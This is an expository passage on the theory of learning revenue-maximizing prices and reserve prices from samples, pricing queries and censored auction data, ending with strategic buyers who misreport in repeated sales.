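Later work, listed in *Learning Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions* (Jin, Lu and Xiao, 2019), has found little more to gain from so few samples. For MHR distributions, the best known guarantee from one sample is 63.5%, and no rule can guarantee more than 64.8%. For regular distributions, choosing the price at random raises the one-sample guarantee from 50% to 50.1%, and cannot raise it to 51.1%. With two samples, the guarantee is 50.9% if the seller charges the higher sample when it is at least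 twice the lower one, and the lower sample otherwise.

The seller can do better if the buyer knows the distribution. In a variant in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), the buyer must accept or refuse a price equal to a times the sample before seeing the sample. The buyer then accepts when v is above a times the average value. For the uniform distribution with a = 1, the buyer accepts half the time and pays 1/2 on average, so the seller earns the full 1/4. But this variant reintroduces an assumption about what the buyer knows, as do the mechanisms that let bidders reveal the distribution.

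### Getting close to the optimum with one buyer

The one-sample guarantee is an average over samples, and a seller who happens to draw a value of 0.95 from the uniform distribution will rarely sell. To come within a fraction ε of the best revenue with probability 1 − δ, the seller needs more data. Jin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization*, a paper mainly about combining value samples with pricing queries, established the exact growth rates when the seller has samples alone:

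- MHR distributions: ε^(−3/2) · log(1/δ)
- Regular distributions: ε^(−3) · log(1/δ)

Both rates are optimal up to constant factors. Earlier upper bounds had an extra factor that grew with log(1/ε).

Regular distributions require more samples because the seller may have to learn about rare buyers. With F(v) = v/(1 + v), a price of p earns p/(p + 1), so the seller must charge at least 99 to come within 1% of the optimum, and only one buyer in 100 accepts a price of 99. The seller has to estimate that acceptance probability with a relative error of about 1%. If the target is ε instead of 1%, about mε of m samples come from such buyers, and a count of that size has a relative error of about 1/√(mε). This falls to ε when m is about ε^(−3), which is a million samples for ε = 0.01.

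The seller does not need to look at values much rarer than that. A seller who ignores every price that sells with probability below *a* loses at most a fraction *a* of the optimal revenue, because the revenue curve is concave.

With an MHR distribution, the best price sells with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%, so rare buyers matter much less. Estimating the revenue of even one price to within ε still takes about ε^(−2) samples, which is more than ε^(−3/2). Huang and colleagues noticed that the seller can find a good price without estimating its revenue that precisely, because the seller only has to know which of two prices earns more. Both prices are judged on the same samples, so if there are too few high values, both estimates fall together. Errors in the comparison come mainly from the samples that lie between the two prices.

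Few samples lie between the best price and a price that earns almost as much. If the best price sells with probability q*, a price that sells with probability q loses at least a fraction (q − q*)²/4 of the optimal revenue. A price that loses only a fraction ε therefore has a sale probability within 2√ε of q*. About a √ε share of the m samples lies between the two prices, and the random error in that share is about √(√ε/m), which falls to ε once m reaches about ε^(−3/2). Worse prices can have sale probabilities further from q*, but their losses grow faster than the random error, so the seller is less likely to choose them by mistake.

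### Why rare high values mislead ERM

Plain ERM can fail even when the distribution is regular. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the best price is 2, which sells half the time and earns 1 on average. A higher price p sells with probability 1/(2(p − 1)), so very high prices earn about 1/2.

As in the earlier example with powers of 4, a few unusually high samples can mislead the seller at any sample size. With 1,000 samples, there is about an 8% chance that at least three are worth 500 or more, and a price of 500 then appears to earn at least 1.5. The average value is also infinite here. Capping the values at a huge number would make the average finite, but it wouldn't help a seller whose samples never reach the cap.

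The remedy is guarded ERM, in which the seller considers only prices that a large enough share of the sampled values meet or exceed. In the version by Jin, Tang and colleagues, the required share is ε/4 for regular distributions. At ε = 0.1 this is 2.5%, so with 1,000 samples at least 25 must meet or exceed a price, which rules out prices that only three unusually high samples support.

To see why the guard works, let η = ε/8. With enough samples, the estimated sale probability has relative error at most η at every price where the true sale probability is at least η. If the true probability is lower, the estimate is below 2η, so the guard removes the price. The seller then chooses only among prices whose revenue it has estimated well. The guard may also remove some good prices, but only ones with a sale probability below 4η, and concavity limits the resulting loss to a fraction 4η of the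 optimal revenue. Estimation error adds about 2η, for a total of about 6η, which is less than ε.

This argument requires accurate estimates at all the remaining prices at once. Earlier proofs bounded the chance of an error at each price and added up the chances, which produced the extra log(1/ε). Jin, Tang and colleagues instead looked at the ratio of the estimated to the true sale probability as the price rises. This ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected value at a higher price, given everything seen at lower prices, equals its current value. A classical inequality for martingales then bounds the chance of a large error at any price by what can happen at the highest price considered. Guo and colleagues had asked in 2019 whether a stronger inequality for rare values existed. Proving the MHR rate required a separate argument that compares nearby prices.

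Huang and colleagues had already shown that no procedure can improve on the ε^(−3) rate. They constructed two regular distributions that require different prices but are hard to tell apart. For ε = 0.01, every price within 3% of the optimum is above 32 for one distribution and below 31 for the other. The distributions differ only in the top 6% of values, where their densities are within about 13% of each other. A seller who could price well for both could also tell them apart, which takes on the order of ε^(−3) samples.

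### What the rates mean in numbers

Ignoring constants and the log(1/δ) factor, an error of 10% requires about 30 samples for MHR distributions and 1,000 for regular ones. An error of 1% requires about 1,000 samples for MHR distributions and 1,000,000 for regular ones.

The omitted constants can be very large. For regular distributions and an error of 1%, the lower bound of Huang and colleagues is a little under 2,000 samples, while the proof by Jin, Tang and colleagues uses about 3.8 billion, with a 5% chance of failure. The true requirement is somewhere between the two. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues on the heavy-tailed example above, guarded ERM came close to the optimum with fewer than 1,000 samples, so the proof's constant is probably far larger than most distributions require. The rates are more useful for comparisons. For example, halving the error takes about eight times as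 much data for regular distributions, and not quite three times as much for MHR ones.

Assumptions other than regularity are also useful. Huang and colleagues showed that, for any distribution, about 1/(sε²) samples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to earn nearly as much as the best price that sells with probability at least s. The distribution in the software market with students and firms is irregular, but if the seller knows that firms make up at least 5% of buyers, about 2,000 samples are enough for an error of 10%, again ignoring constants. If values lie between 1 and H, the optimal price sells with probability at least 1/H, so the bound becomes H/ε².

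### Several different bidders

With n bidders whose values come from different distributions, the seller needs samples from each distribution. Cole and Roughgarden proved that a number of samples per bidder polynomial in n and 1/ε is both necessary and sufficient.

The dependence on n is surprising because it disappears if the problem is made slightly easier in any of three ways. If the seller has a copy of the item for every bidder, it can set each price separately. If the bidders all share one regular distribution, a number of samples that depends only on ε is enough. If the seller accepts a quarter of the optimal revenue, one sample per bidder is enough.

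Cole and Roughgarden's procedure runs Myerson's auction on the empirical distributions, after excluding the highest samples. It is hard to analyse because virtual values depend on the density f(v). A seller can estimate the share of values above v quite accurately, but no number of samples gives an accurate density at every point if the density can change abruptly. The t-level auctions of Morgenstern and Roughgarden avoid estimating densities, but they need about 1/ε thresholds per bidder, so learning one takes about n/ε³ samples when values lie in [0,1].

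Guo and colleagues reduced this to about n/ε² and found nearly tight rates for the other standard classes. They used a single procedure throughout, the dominated empirical Myerson auction, in which the seller deliberately underestimates demand and then uses the auction that would be optimal if the underestimate were correct.

**Lowering the estimates.** For each bidder and each value v, let q be the share of that bidder's m samples that are at least v. The seller replaces q with

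q − √(2q(1 − q)L/m) − 4L/m, where L = ln(2mn/δ),

or with zero if this is negative. The amount subtracted is roughly the largest sampling error that the seller has to worry about. Suppose there are 5 bidders, 10,000 samples from each, and δ = 0.05. A value that half the samples reach then gets a probability of about 46.7% instead of 50%. A value that 5% reach gets about 3.2%, and a value that only 1% reach gets zero.

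So the procedure discounts rare high values automatically. Guarded ERM also discounts them, but the seller has to choose a cut-off that suits the class of distributions. In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, a cut-off meant for values between 1 and 100 made learning much slower on the heavy-tailed example. Their procedure did almost exactly as well as guarded ERM with the correct cut-off, and it required no information about the class.

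The seller computes ironed virtual values from the lowered distributions and runs Myerson's auction with them. The new bidders' reports don't affect the estimates, so the auction is truthful.

**Using revenue monotonicity.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the true distributions dominate the lowered ones, so each bidder's value is at least as likely to exceed any given amount as the seller assumed. With one buyer, this cannot lower revenue, because a fixed price sells at least as often when values are higher.

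With several bidders, an auction's revenue may fall when bidders' values rise. For example, an auction might sell to Bob for 1 whenever he will pay it, and otherwise offer the item to Ann for 10. If Bob's values rise, Ann may be offered the item less often. In 2016, however, Nikhil Devanur, Zhiyi Huang and Christos-Alexandros Psomas proved that an auction that is optimal for the lowered distributions earns at least as much on the true distributions as on the lowered ones.

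Because the lowered distributions still depend on the sample, Guo and colleagues compare them with a "doubly shaded" version of the true distributions, in which they subtract about twice the sampling error from each true probability. The seller's estimates dominate this version, so the seller earns at least the optimal revenue for it. The proof must then show that the optimal revenue for the doubly shaded distributions is close to the true optimum.

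The last step relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence one sample gives, on average, for telling two distributions apart. For each bidder, the divergence between the true and the shaded distribution is about 1/m, ignoring logarithms. This makes sense because the shading is about as large as the sampling error with m observations. The bidders are independent, so their divergences add up to about n/m, and telling the two situations apart takes about m/n samples.

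Suppose values lie in [0,1] and some auction earned at least 2ε more on the true distributions than on the shaded ones. Its average revenue over about 1/ε² samples would then be enough to tell the two apart. If m/n is well above 1/ε², that many samples can't distinguish them, so no auction's revenue can differ by that much. The two optimal revenues are therefore close, and m of about n/ε² is enough. The test is only part of the proof, and nobody has to run it.

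The same argument gives the other rates, each of which is n times the number of runs needed to estimate an auction's revenue. For regular distributions, the proof first caps values at about 1/ε times the optimal revenue, which loses little revenue. Revenue can still vary so much that estimating it takes about ε^(−3) runs. For MHR distributions, a cap at about log(1/ε) times the optimal revenue is enough, so the number of runs is close to ε^(−2).

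The table gives the number of samples per bidder, without constants and logarithmic factors. The last two columns are for 10 bidders and H = 100.

| Distributions | Rate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | n/ε³ | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| MHR | n/ε² | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Values in [1,H] | nH/ε² | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Values in [0,1], additive error | n/ε² | 1,000 | 100,000 |

### Why the number of bidders matters

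Guo and colleagues proved lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, one bidder has a known value and wins by default. Each other bidder's value is drawn from one of two similar distributions, "high" or "low", and the seller has to work out which.

For regular distributions, the default bidder's value is 3/2. A low bidder's virtual value is always 1, so it should never win. A high bidder's virtual value is 1 for values up to 1 + 1/ε and 2 for values above that, so it should beat the default bidder when its value is above 1 + 1/ε. With 10 bidders and ε = 0.1, the seller therefore has to decide whether to sell to a bidder whose value is above 11.

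Only a fraction ε/n of a bidder's samples, or one in 100 in the example, are above this point. Even there, the densities of the two distributions differ only by a factor of about 1 ± ε, so the seller needs about 1/ε² of these rare samples to tell them apart. That takes n/ε³ samples in all. If the seller has far fewer, it will misjudge a substantial share of the bidders. Each mistake reduces revenue only slightly, because the bidder rarely has such a high value, but together they reduce it by a fraction on the order of ε.

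The proof of the lower bound for MHR distributions uses discrete distributions, such as those over whole numbers. For continuous MHR distributions, the best lower bound that Jin, Lu and Xiao report is n/ε^(3/2), so their true rate could be lower than the one in the table.

### Learning only a common reserve price

A seller can avoid the factor n by using a simpler auction, a second-price auction with the same reserve price for every bidder. Its outcome depends only on the two highest bids, so the seller can learn the best reserve from the distributions of those two bids and ignore who made them. Jin, Lu and Xiao proved that this removes n from the rates in the table, so the rate for regular distributions, for example, is 1/ε³.

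Their procedure also lowers the empirical probabilities before choosing the reserve. But the two highest bids are correlated even when the bidders' values are independent, so the information-theoretic argument doesn't apply. They instead bounded the change in revenue directly. If values have a known upper limit, the result holds even when the bidders' values are correlated.

When all bidders share one regular distribution, this simpler auction is optimal. When their distributions differ, it can earn much less than the optimal auction. In the earlier example, where Ann's value is uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2], the optimal auction earns about 0.646. The best common reserve is 0.75, which earns about 0.557, or 86% of the optimum. Cole and Roughgarden note that in some cases no common reserve earns more than half the optimum.

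A common reserve may still be the better choice when data are scarce. Suppose 100 bidders have values in [0,1] and the seller has records of 10,000 past auctions in which everyone bid truthfully. If we ignore constants, the rates suggest an error of about 0.01 for the common reserve and 0.1 for the full auction. By this rough measure, the full auction is worth learning only if its optimal revenue is at least 0.09 higher than that of the best common reserve.

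## What can be learned from purchases and refusals alone?

When every buyer appears just once, a seller that posts prices gets honest answers, but each is only a yes or a no. If a buyer accepts 0.5, the seller can infer that the buyer would also have accepted 0.4, but not whether the buyer would have accepted 0.6. A refusal at 0.5 rules out a sale to that buyer at 0.6, but the buyer might have accepted 0.4. A sample of the buyer's value, by contrast, would show how the buyer responds to every price.

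The gap between what a seller can learn from a buyer's value and from a purchase or refusal is widest when the seller has a single observation. For a regular distribution, charging one sampled value guarantees half the optimal revenue. *Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) points out that observing whether one buyer accepts a price guarantees no positive fraction of the optimal revenue, whatever price the seller tests.

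The seller can estimate the sale probability at a price by offering that price to many buyers. The standard error is at most 5 percentage points after 100 offers and half a point after 10,000. But each offer goes to a real buyer who could have been offered a better price. If values are uniform on [0,1], a price of 0.9 earns 0.09 per buyer on average instead of the optimal 0.25, so 1,000 offers at 0.9 reduce the seller's expected revenue by about 160.

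### Learning while selling

In *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton worked out how much of this loss is unavoidable. The IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits their paper with starting the field of learning from experience with posted prices. Their seller has unlimited copies of an item and meets T buyers in turn, each of whom wants at most one copy. Each buyer values a copy at between 0 and 1, and the unavoidable regret depends heavily on how these values differ from one another.

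If every buyer has the same value v, the seller only has to find v. A price slightly above v loses the whole sale, while a price slightly below v loses only the difference. Bisection ignores this asymmetry and can lose a sale at nearly every one of its roughly log₂ T steps.

The seller does better by approaching v from below. Suppose the seller knows that v lies in an interval of length L. It starts with the lower end as its price and adds L² with each new buyer until one refuses. It makes at most about 1/L sales before the refusal, each at most L below v, so it loses at most about 1 on these sales and at most 1 more on the refusal. The seller now knows v to within L² and starts again from the last accepted price with smaller steps. The interval shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Once it is shorter than 1/T, the seller can charge its lower end to all remaining buyers and lose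 at most 1 in total.

With a million buyers, five such rounds are enough, and the total loss is at most about 12. Squaring the number of buyers, T, doubles the steps in a bisection but adds only one round here, so regret grows like log log T. Kleinberg and Leighton proved that this rate is the best possible, as *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) notes.

When values differ, one refusal no longer rules out higher prices, and the seller has to estimate the average revenue of each price it considers. Suppose it considers only K evenly spaced prices. The best price may lie between two of them. Rounding it down to the grid loses no sales and costs at most 1/K on each, or T/K over all buyers. The seller must also find out which of the K prices earns most, and standard bandit procedures lose about √(KT) in doing so. Regret is therefore about

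T/K + √(KT).

A finer grid lowers the first term and raises the second. They are equal at K = T^(1/3), where each is T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000, that is 100 prices and a loss of about 10,000 from each term, or 20,000 in all. If values are uniform, the best price would earn 250,000.

This calculation doesn't require the values to come from a distribution. Bandit procedures that choose prices partly at random achieve regret of about √(KT) on any sequence of values, as long as the values don't depend on the seller's random choices.

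Without further assumptions the seller can't do much better, even if values come from a fixed distribution, because the revenue curve may have a single narrow peak. Suppose K prices all earn the same, except one, which earns about 1/K more per buyer. Detecting a difference that small takes about K² offers at a price, and the seller may have to test all K prices, so it needs about K³ buyers. If K = T^(1/3), that is all T buyers. A seller that never finds the peak loses about T/K, which is again T^(2/3).

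Many revenue curves are rounded at the top instead. For uniform values, a price p earns (p − 1/2)² less per buyer than the best price, 1/2, so charging 0.55 loses only 1% of revenue. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best price, the grid price nearest to it loses about 1/K² per buyer, or T/K² in total.

Curvature also makes poor prices easier to reject. To rule out a price that earns Δ less than the best, the seller needs about log T/Δ² offers, each of which costs Δ, so the total cost is about log T/Δ. A price j steps from the best has a Δ of about j²/K² and therefore costs about K² log T/j². The sum of 1/j² stays bounded however many prices there are, so all the poor prices together cost about K² log T. Setting this equal to T/K² gives

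K = (T/log T)^(1/4),

and regret of about √(T log T). For a million buyers, K is about 16 and the two losses add up to about 7,400, ignoring constants. The small grid is a gamble, however. If the revenue curve actually has a narrow peak between two of the 16 prices, the seller can lose up to 1/16 per buyer, or 62,500.

According to *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), Kleinberg and Leighton guarantee regret of at most C√(T log T) for random values, under assumptions on the demand curve and with a constant C that depends on the distribution. They also proved that no procedure's regret can grow more slowly than √T.

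One reason for the √T limit is that the best price may be uninformative. Suppose that, for prices p near 1/2, the sale probability is 1/2 − b(p − 1/2), where the seller doesn't know b. If b = 1, as for uniform values, the best price is 1/2. If b = 1.1, it is about 0.477. Half of the buyers accept a price of 1/2 whatever b is, so a seller that settles on 1/2 never finds out whether a lower price would have earned more.

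To learn b, the seller has to set prices away from 1/2. If b is 1, the revenue lost and the evidence gained both grow with the square of the price's distance from 1/2, so the revenue lost per unit of evidence is the same at every distance. The seller loses about 1/δ² in revenue by telling apart two values of b that differ by δ, and about Tδ² by failing to tell them apart. Both losses are about √T when δ = T^(−1/4).

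Like curvature at the top, assuming that the distribution is regular also helps. Jin, Tang and colleagues report that Sahil Singla and Yifan Wang achieved regret of about √T, up to logarithmic factors, for regular distributions.

### Testing prices before choosing one

A seller can also separate testing from selling. Paes Leme and colleagues describe a common practice in which a platform experiments on a small share of its traffic, say 1%, and uses the results to set prices for the rest. Revenue lost in the experiment then matters little, and the platform mainly wants to keep the experiment small. Using a small random share also gives recurring buyers less reason to distort their answers. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study the behaviour of such buyers in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*.

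The pricing-query complexity is the number of queries the seller needs to find a price within ε of the best. Paes Leme and colleagues established the rates for values between 0 and 1 and additive error, up to logarithmic factors:

| Distributions | Value samples | Pricing queries |
|---|---|---|
| Any | ε^(−2) | ε^(−3) |
| Regular | ε^(−2) | ε^(−2) |
| MHR | ε^(−3/2) | ε^(−2) |

For an arbitrary distribution, the seller can test every multiple of ε with about ε^(−2) queries each. At ε = 0.01 this takes about a million queries. With samples, 10,000 are enough, because each one counts towards the estimate for every price. The example with one narrow peak shows that the seller can't avoid the extra factor of 1/ε.

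Regularity removes this factor because it rules out narrow peaks. A regular distribution's revenue curve has only one peak, but that alone would not rule out a spike between the tested prices. Paes Leme and colleagues proved a stronger property, which they call relative flatness. If four evenly spaced prices earn almost the same, no price between them can earn much more, as long as the highest of the four is not many times the lowest.

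Their procedure uses this property to narrow the search for the best price. It divides an interval of prices into quarters, estimates revenue at the five endpoints, and discards the parts that cannot contain a much better price. It never has more than three intervals left to search, and the number of rounds grows only as a power of log(1/ε), so the total stays close to ε^(−2).

A seller that tried to learn the whole distribution first would need more data. Paes Leme and colleagues show that this takes at least about ε^(−2.5) queries, even for regular distributions. The seller would have to search the entire range for small bumps in the density, most of which don't affect the best price.

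The MHR condition helps a seller who has samples, but not one who has only queries. With queries, the seller has to offer two nearby prices to different buyers, so the sampling errors don't cancel as they do with samples.

### What one value sample adds

A multiplicative guarantee, meaning a guarantee of a fixed percentage of the optimal revenue, is harder to achieve than an additive one. Jin, Tang and colleagues prove that no finite number of queries is enough for it, even if the seller knows that values are uniform on [0,a] for some a of at most 1. Their proof uses the case in which buyers refuse every positive price the seller tests, so the seller must name a final price without knowing how small the values are.

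With a fixed number of queries, the seller can use only finitely many prices, including the final one, so some a > 0 is smaller than all the positive ones. If values are uniform on [0,a], buyers refuse every one of those positive prices, and the seller earns nothing. If the seller picks its prices at random, a can still be small enough to make this outcome almost certain. The additive guarantee still holds because the best possible revenue is only a/4.

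One value sample solves the problem for the standard classes of distributions. The sample is unlikely to come from the extreme top or bottom of the distribution, so it gives a range of prices that very probably includes a useful starting point. In the proof, with a 5% overall chance of failure, the top of this range is more than 600 million times the bottom. But the range contains only about 2,000 prices spaced 1% apart, so a binary search that repeats its queries to guard against chance needs about 11 halvings. A very rough prior guess at the optimal revenue would work as well as the sample.

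After this step, queries alone are enough to find a near-optimal price. The table compares the number of queries needed with the sample-only rates, omitting constants and the dependence on the failure probability. The figures are for ε = 0.01.

| Distributions | Samples alone | Queries after one sample |
|---|---|---|
| MHR | ε^(−3/2), or 1,000 | ε^(−2), or 10,000 |
| Quasi-MHR | ε^(−2), or 10,000 | ε^(−3), or 1,000,000 |
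| Regular | ε^(−3), or 1,000,000 | ε^(−3), or 1,000,000 |

A distribution is quasi-MHR if the average hazard rate between 0 and p never falls as p rises. The hazard rate itself may fall in places, which MHR does not allow.

For quasi-MHR distributions, the seller can replace queries with samples gradually. For any c between 0 and 1, about ε^(−(2−c)) samples and ε^(−(2+c)) queries are enough. At ε = 0.01, a seller with 100 samples needs about a million queries, and one with 1,000 samples needs about 100,000. A seller with a large enough multiple of 10,000 samples needs no queries.

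The seller uses the samples to draw up a shortlist of prices. It divides the plausible prices into intervals and picks the price in each that would have earned the most on the samples. It then uses queries to compare the prices on the shortlist. With more samples, it can use wider intervals, which makes the shortlist shorter.

For MHR distributions, having some of the required samples hardly helps. In the proof, the seller has to distinguish two MHR distributions that require different prices. Each sample provides evidence of about ε^(3/2) and each query at most about ε², and the total has to reach a fixed amount. At ε = 0.01, 1,000 samples would be enough on their own. With 100 samples, the seller has a tenth of the required evidence and still needs about 9,000 queries instead of 10,000.

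Regular distributions behave similarly, although for them a query is about as informative as a sample. This is because the seller mainly needs to learn how often rare buyers accept a very high price, and can test that price directly.

### Auctions that hide low bids

A seller learns more from a second-price auction with a reserve than from a posted price. If two or more bidders meet the reserve, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the seller sees one bidder's exact value. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour (2015), in *Regret Minimization for Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions*, showed that the seller can then achieve regret of about √T for any distribution, if all bids are independent draws from it. Their seller sees only its revenue after each auction, as *Algorithmic Chaining and the Role of Partial Feedback in Online Nonparametric Learning* (2017) points out. With posted prices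 and no assumption about curvature, regret would be about T^(2/3), or 10,000 instead of 1,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

The improvement comes from competition between bidders. Suppose there are two bidders, the reserve is low, and the second-highest bid is above 0.5 in a quarter of auctions. This happens only when both values are above 0.5, so each bidder's value is above 0.5 half the time. The seller can make the same calculation at every price above the reserve, and can therefore estimate the revenue from any higher reserve without trying it. By contrast, a shop that sells to one customer at a low price learns nothing about how much more the customer would have paid.

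A low reserve is therefore a good starting point. In this procedure, the seller raises the reserve only when its estimates show that lower ones are not optimal. To infer the distribution from second-highest bids, the seller must know the number of bidders, or at least how that number varies.

If the seller also sees the highest bid, it needs fewer assumptions. *Algorithmic Chaining* proves a √T bound for arbitrary sequences of bids in that case. Jin, Lu and Xiao show that a seller that sees the two highest bids of every past auction can keep its total loss to about √(T log T), even when the bidders have different distributions. The reserve it estimates after t auctions loses about √(log t/t) per auction, and these losses add up to that total.

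Many sellers have only old records from auctions in which the reserve was already high. Bidders with values below the reserve stayed away, so the data are censored. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (Marla, Xu and Zhou, 2026) studies a seller who knows how many bidders faced the old reserve, sees the bids of those who met it, and must choose a new reserve without further experiments.

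In their main example, the old reserve is 1 and about 78% of bidders have values below it. Two MHR distributions fit the records equally well. In the first, the hazard rate is 3/2 everywhere below 1. In the second, it is zero up to 1/4, so nobody has a value below 1/4, and 2 from there to 1. Above 1, both have a hazard rate of 2. At the best reserve, the price times the hazard rate equals 1, so the best reserve is 2/3 for the first distribution and 1/2 for the second. The seller cannot learn which distribution is right by running more auctions at a reserve of 1.

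Under MHR, the records identify a best reserve in two situations:

- Revenue has not yet begun to fall at the old reserve. The best reserve is then at or above the old one, where the seller can see the bids.
- The censored share is as large as MHR allows. The hazard rate below the old reserve can't exceed the rate just above it, so this forces it to be constant and determines the whole distribution.

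In the example, the second situation would require about 86% of bidders to have values below 1, and the best reserve would then be 1/2. The first situation is impossible whenever more than about 63% of bidders are censored, so a seller whose reserve excludes most bidders usually cannot identify the best reserve.

When the records are consistent with several optimal reserves, Marla and colleagues choose the reserve with the smallest worst-case loss over all MHR distributions that fit the records. In the example with three bidders, this reserve is about 0.621. It is too high for some of these distributions and too low for others, and the largest loss is the same in both cases, about 1% of revenue. Keeping the old reserve of 1 would lose about 6% under the first distribution and 16% under the second.

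To compute this compromise, the seller needs only the old reserve, the number of bidders, the censored share, and the hazard rate just above the old reserve. The hazard rate is harder to estimate than the censored share because only bids close to the old reserve are informative about it. The loss from censoring remains however many past bidders the seller has data on, but the additional loss from estimation shrinks as N^(−2/5) with N past bidders, so reducing it tenfold takes about 316 times as much data.

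The loss depends heavily on what the seller assumes about the distribution's shape. In another of their examples, where the seller knows the censored share and the visible part of the distribution exactly, the smallest worst-case loss is 1.65% of optimal revenue if the seller assumes MHR, 4.66% if it assumes only regularity, and 22% if it assumes nothing about the shape. Fitting a standard family of distributions to the visible bids can't replace a shape assumption, because a family can fit those bids perfectly and still be wrong about the hidden ones.

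Marla and colleagues tested their rule on eBay auctions of Palm Pilot handheld computers, taking each bidder's highest bid as that bidder's value. They took auctions that opened at a dollar or less, hid the bids below an artificial reserve, used the remaining bids to choose a new reserve, and evaluated it on other bidders. The table gives the revenue lost as a percentage of the optimal revenue from those bidders. The Weibull column gives the loss from a standard parametric fit.

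| Artificial reserve | Their rule | Weibull fit | Keeping the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $155 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| $199 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 10.8% |
| $219 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 27.7% |

The results were less consistent when sellers had set the opening bids themselves. eBay doesn't record people who looked at an auction and stayed away, so Marla and colleagues assumed that every auction would have attracted as many bidders as those opening at a dollar or less. At an opening bid of $50, this assumption gave a censored share of 35%, although only about 14% of the estimated value distribution lay below $50. Their rule lost 6.9% there, compared with 3.4% for the Weibull fit, but it did better than that fit at the other seven common opening bids.

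The rule also depends on MHR roughly holding. In the Xbox auctions from the same data, the estimated hazard rate fell significantly over part of the range, and the rule lost heavily at the highest artificial reserve.

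## What happens when agents know that their behaviour will be used?

Unlike a buyer who appears only once, a recurring buyer may have a reason to refuse prices it would gladly pay.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.8 in each of 100 rounds. The seller announces that it will charge 0.2 for the first five rounds and 0.7 for the next five. For the remaining 90, it will charge whichever of the two prices earned more. The buyer can accept every offer, or refuse 0.7 during the trial so that the seller goes back to 0.2.

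| Buyer's behaviour | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every offer | 3 + 0.5 + 9 = 12.5 | 1 + 3.5 + 63 = 67.5 |
| Refuses 0.7 during the trial | 3 + 0 + 54 = 57 | 1 + 0 + 18 = 19 |

The lie costs the buyer 0.5 during the trial and gains it 45 afterwards. The seller loses more than two thirds of its revenue.

### Strategic regret

Ordinary regret does not measure this loss, because it takes the buyer's observed behaviour as given. The lying buyer behaved like someone who values the item at less than 0.7. For such a buyer, the better of the two prices is 0.2, which would have earned 20 over 100 rounds. The seller earned 19, so its regret is 1. With the honest buyer, its regret is 70 − 67.5 = 2.5, so by this measure the seller does better when the buyer lies.

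Amin and colleagues point out that every no-regret procedure has this weakness. If the buyer accepts only very low prices, the seller learns to charge very low prices, and the smaller its regret, the sooner it does so. They therefore proposed strategic regret, which compares the seller with one who posts the best fixed price p* to a truthful buyer. Over T rounds it equals

T · p* · Pr(v ≥ p*) − the seller's expected revenue,

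where the revenue comes from a buyer who knows the seller's algorithm and responds to it in the way that is best for the buyer. In the example, strategic regret is 70 − 19 = 51 if the seller can use only the two prices. If it can use any price, p* is 0.8 and strategic regret is 61.

This measure is the worst case over distributions of values but not over the buyer's behaviour, since the buyer is selfish rather than malicious. With several buyers, there may be more than one equilibrium, and Huh and Kandasamy use the same term for the seller's loss in the worst one.

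### Why patience limits what the seller can earn

Whether a lie pays depends on how much the buyer cares about later rounds. Amin and colleagues multiply the buyer's gain in round t by a weight γ_t, which is at most 1 and never rises over time, while the seller values all rounds equally. They had online advertising in mind, where an advertiser wants to reach people soon after they have looked at its product. The sum of the weights,

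T_γ = γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_T,

is the buyer's discounted horizon. If the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, the horizon is close to 1/(1 − γ) when T is large. It is 2 rounds for γ = 0.5 and 100 rounds for γ = 0.99. For a buyer who doesn't discount, it is T.

Amin and colleagues proved that for every pricing algorithm there is a buyer from whom the seller's strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. The proof turns the repeated game into a single sale. The seller asks the buyer for its value and simulates how a buyer with that value would play the repeated game. The seller then picks one simulated round at random, with probability proportional to its discount weight, and carries out that round's outcome. The buyer's expected gain from a report is the discounted gain from the corresponding play, divided by T_γ. The single sale is therefore truthful, by the same argument that proves the revelation principle.

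In any truthful sale, the seller's revenue falls well short of the buyer's value for some buyers. Amin and colleagues prove that this shortfall is at least 1/10, but the bound is loose. If values are uniform on [0,1], the average value is 1/2 and no truthful sale earns more than 1/4 on average, so the shortfall must be at least 1/4 for some value. Multiplying the shortfall by T_γ gives the discounted loss in the repeated game, and the undiscounted loss is at least as large. Amin and colleagues show that this last step holds even though a buyer may pay more than its value in one round to get better prices later.

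The bound is T/12 when the buyer doesn't discount, so the seller loses a constant share of revenue however long it learns. The seller can still soon get a good estimate of the distribution of the buyer's values if it draws prices at random and never adjusts them, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But it can't profit from the estimate, because the buyer's answers change as soon as the prices depend on them. A seller with many buyers has more options, such as adding randomness to its updates so that no single buyer has much influence.

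### Two algorithms for impatient buyers

Amin and colleagues gave one algorithm for a buyer whose value never changes and another for a buyer whose value varies from round to round.

In the first, called Monotone, the seller starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by β after each refusal, and stops changing it once the buyer accepts. The buyer's best response is to refuse up to some round and accept from then on. By waiting one more round, it gives up that round's gain and lowers all later prices by a fraction 1 − β. If β = √T/(1 + √T), strategic regret is at most

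√T · (4vT_γ + 2v ln(1/v)) + v,

which is of the order of T_γ√T.

With 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. An honest buyer with value 0.8 refuses 23 times. A strategic buyer with γ = 0.5 refuses only once more and then pays 0.788, so the seller loses about 140 of a possible 8,000. If γ = 0.99, the buyer refuses 92 times, the price falls to 0.40, and the seller loses half of the possible revenue.

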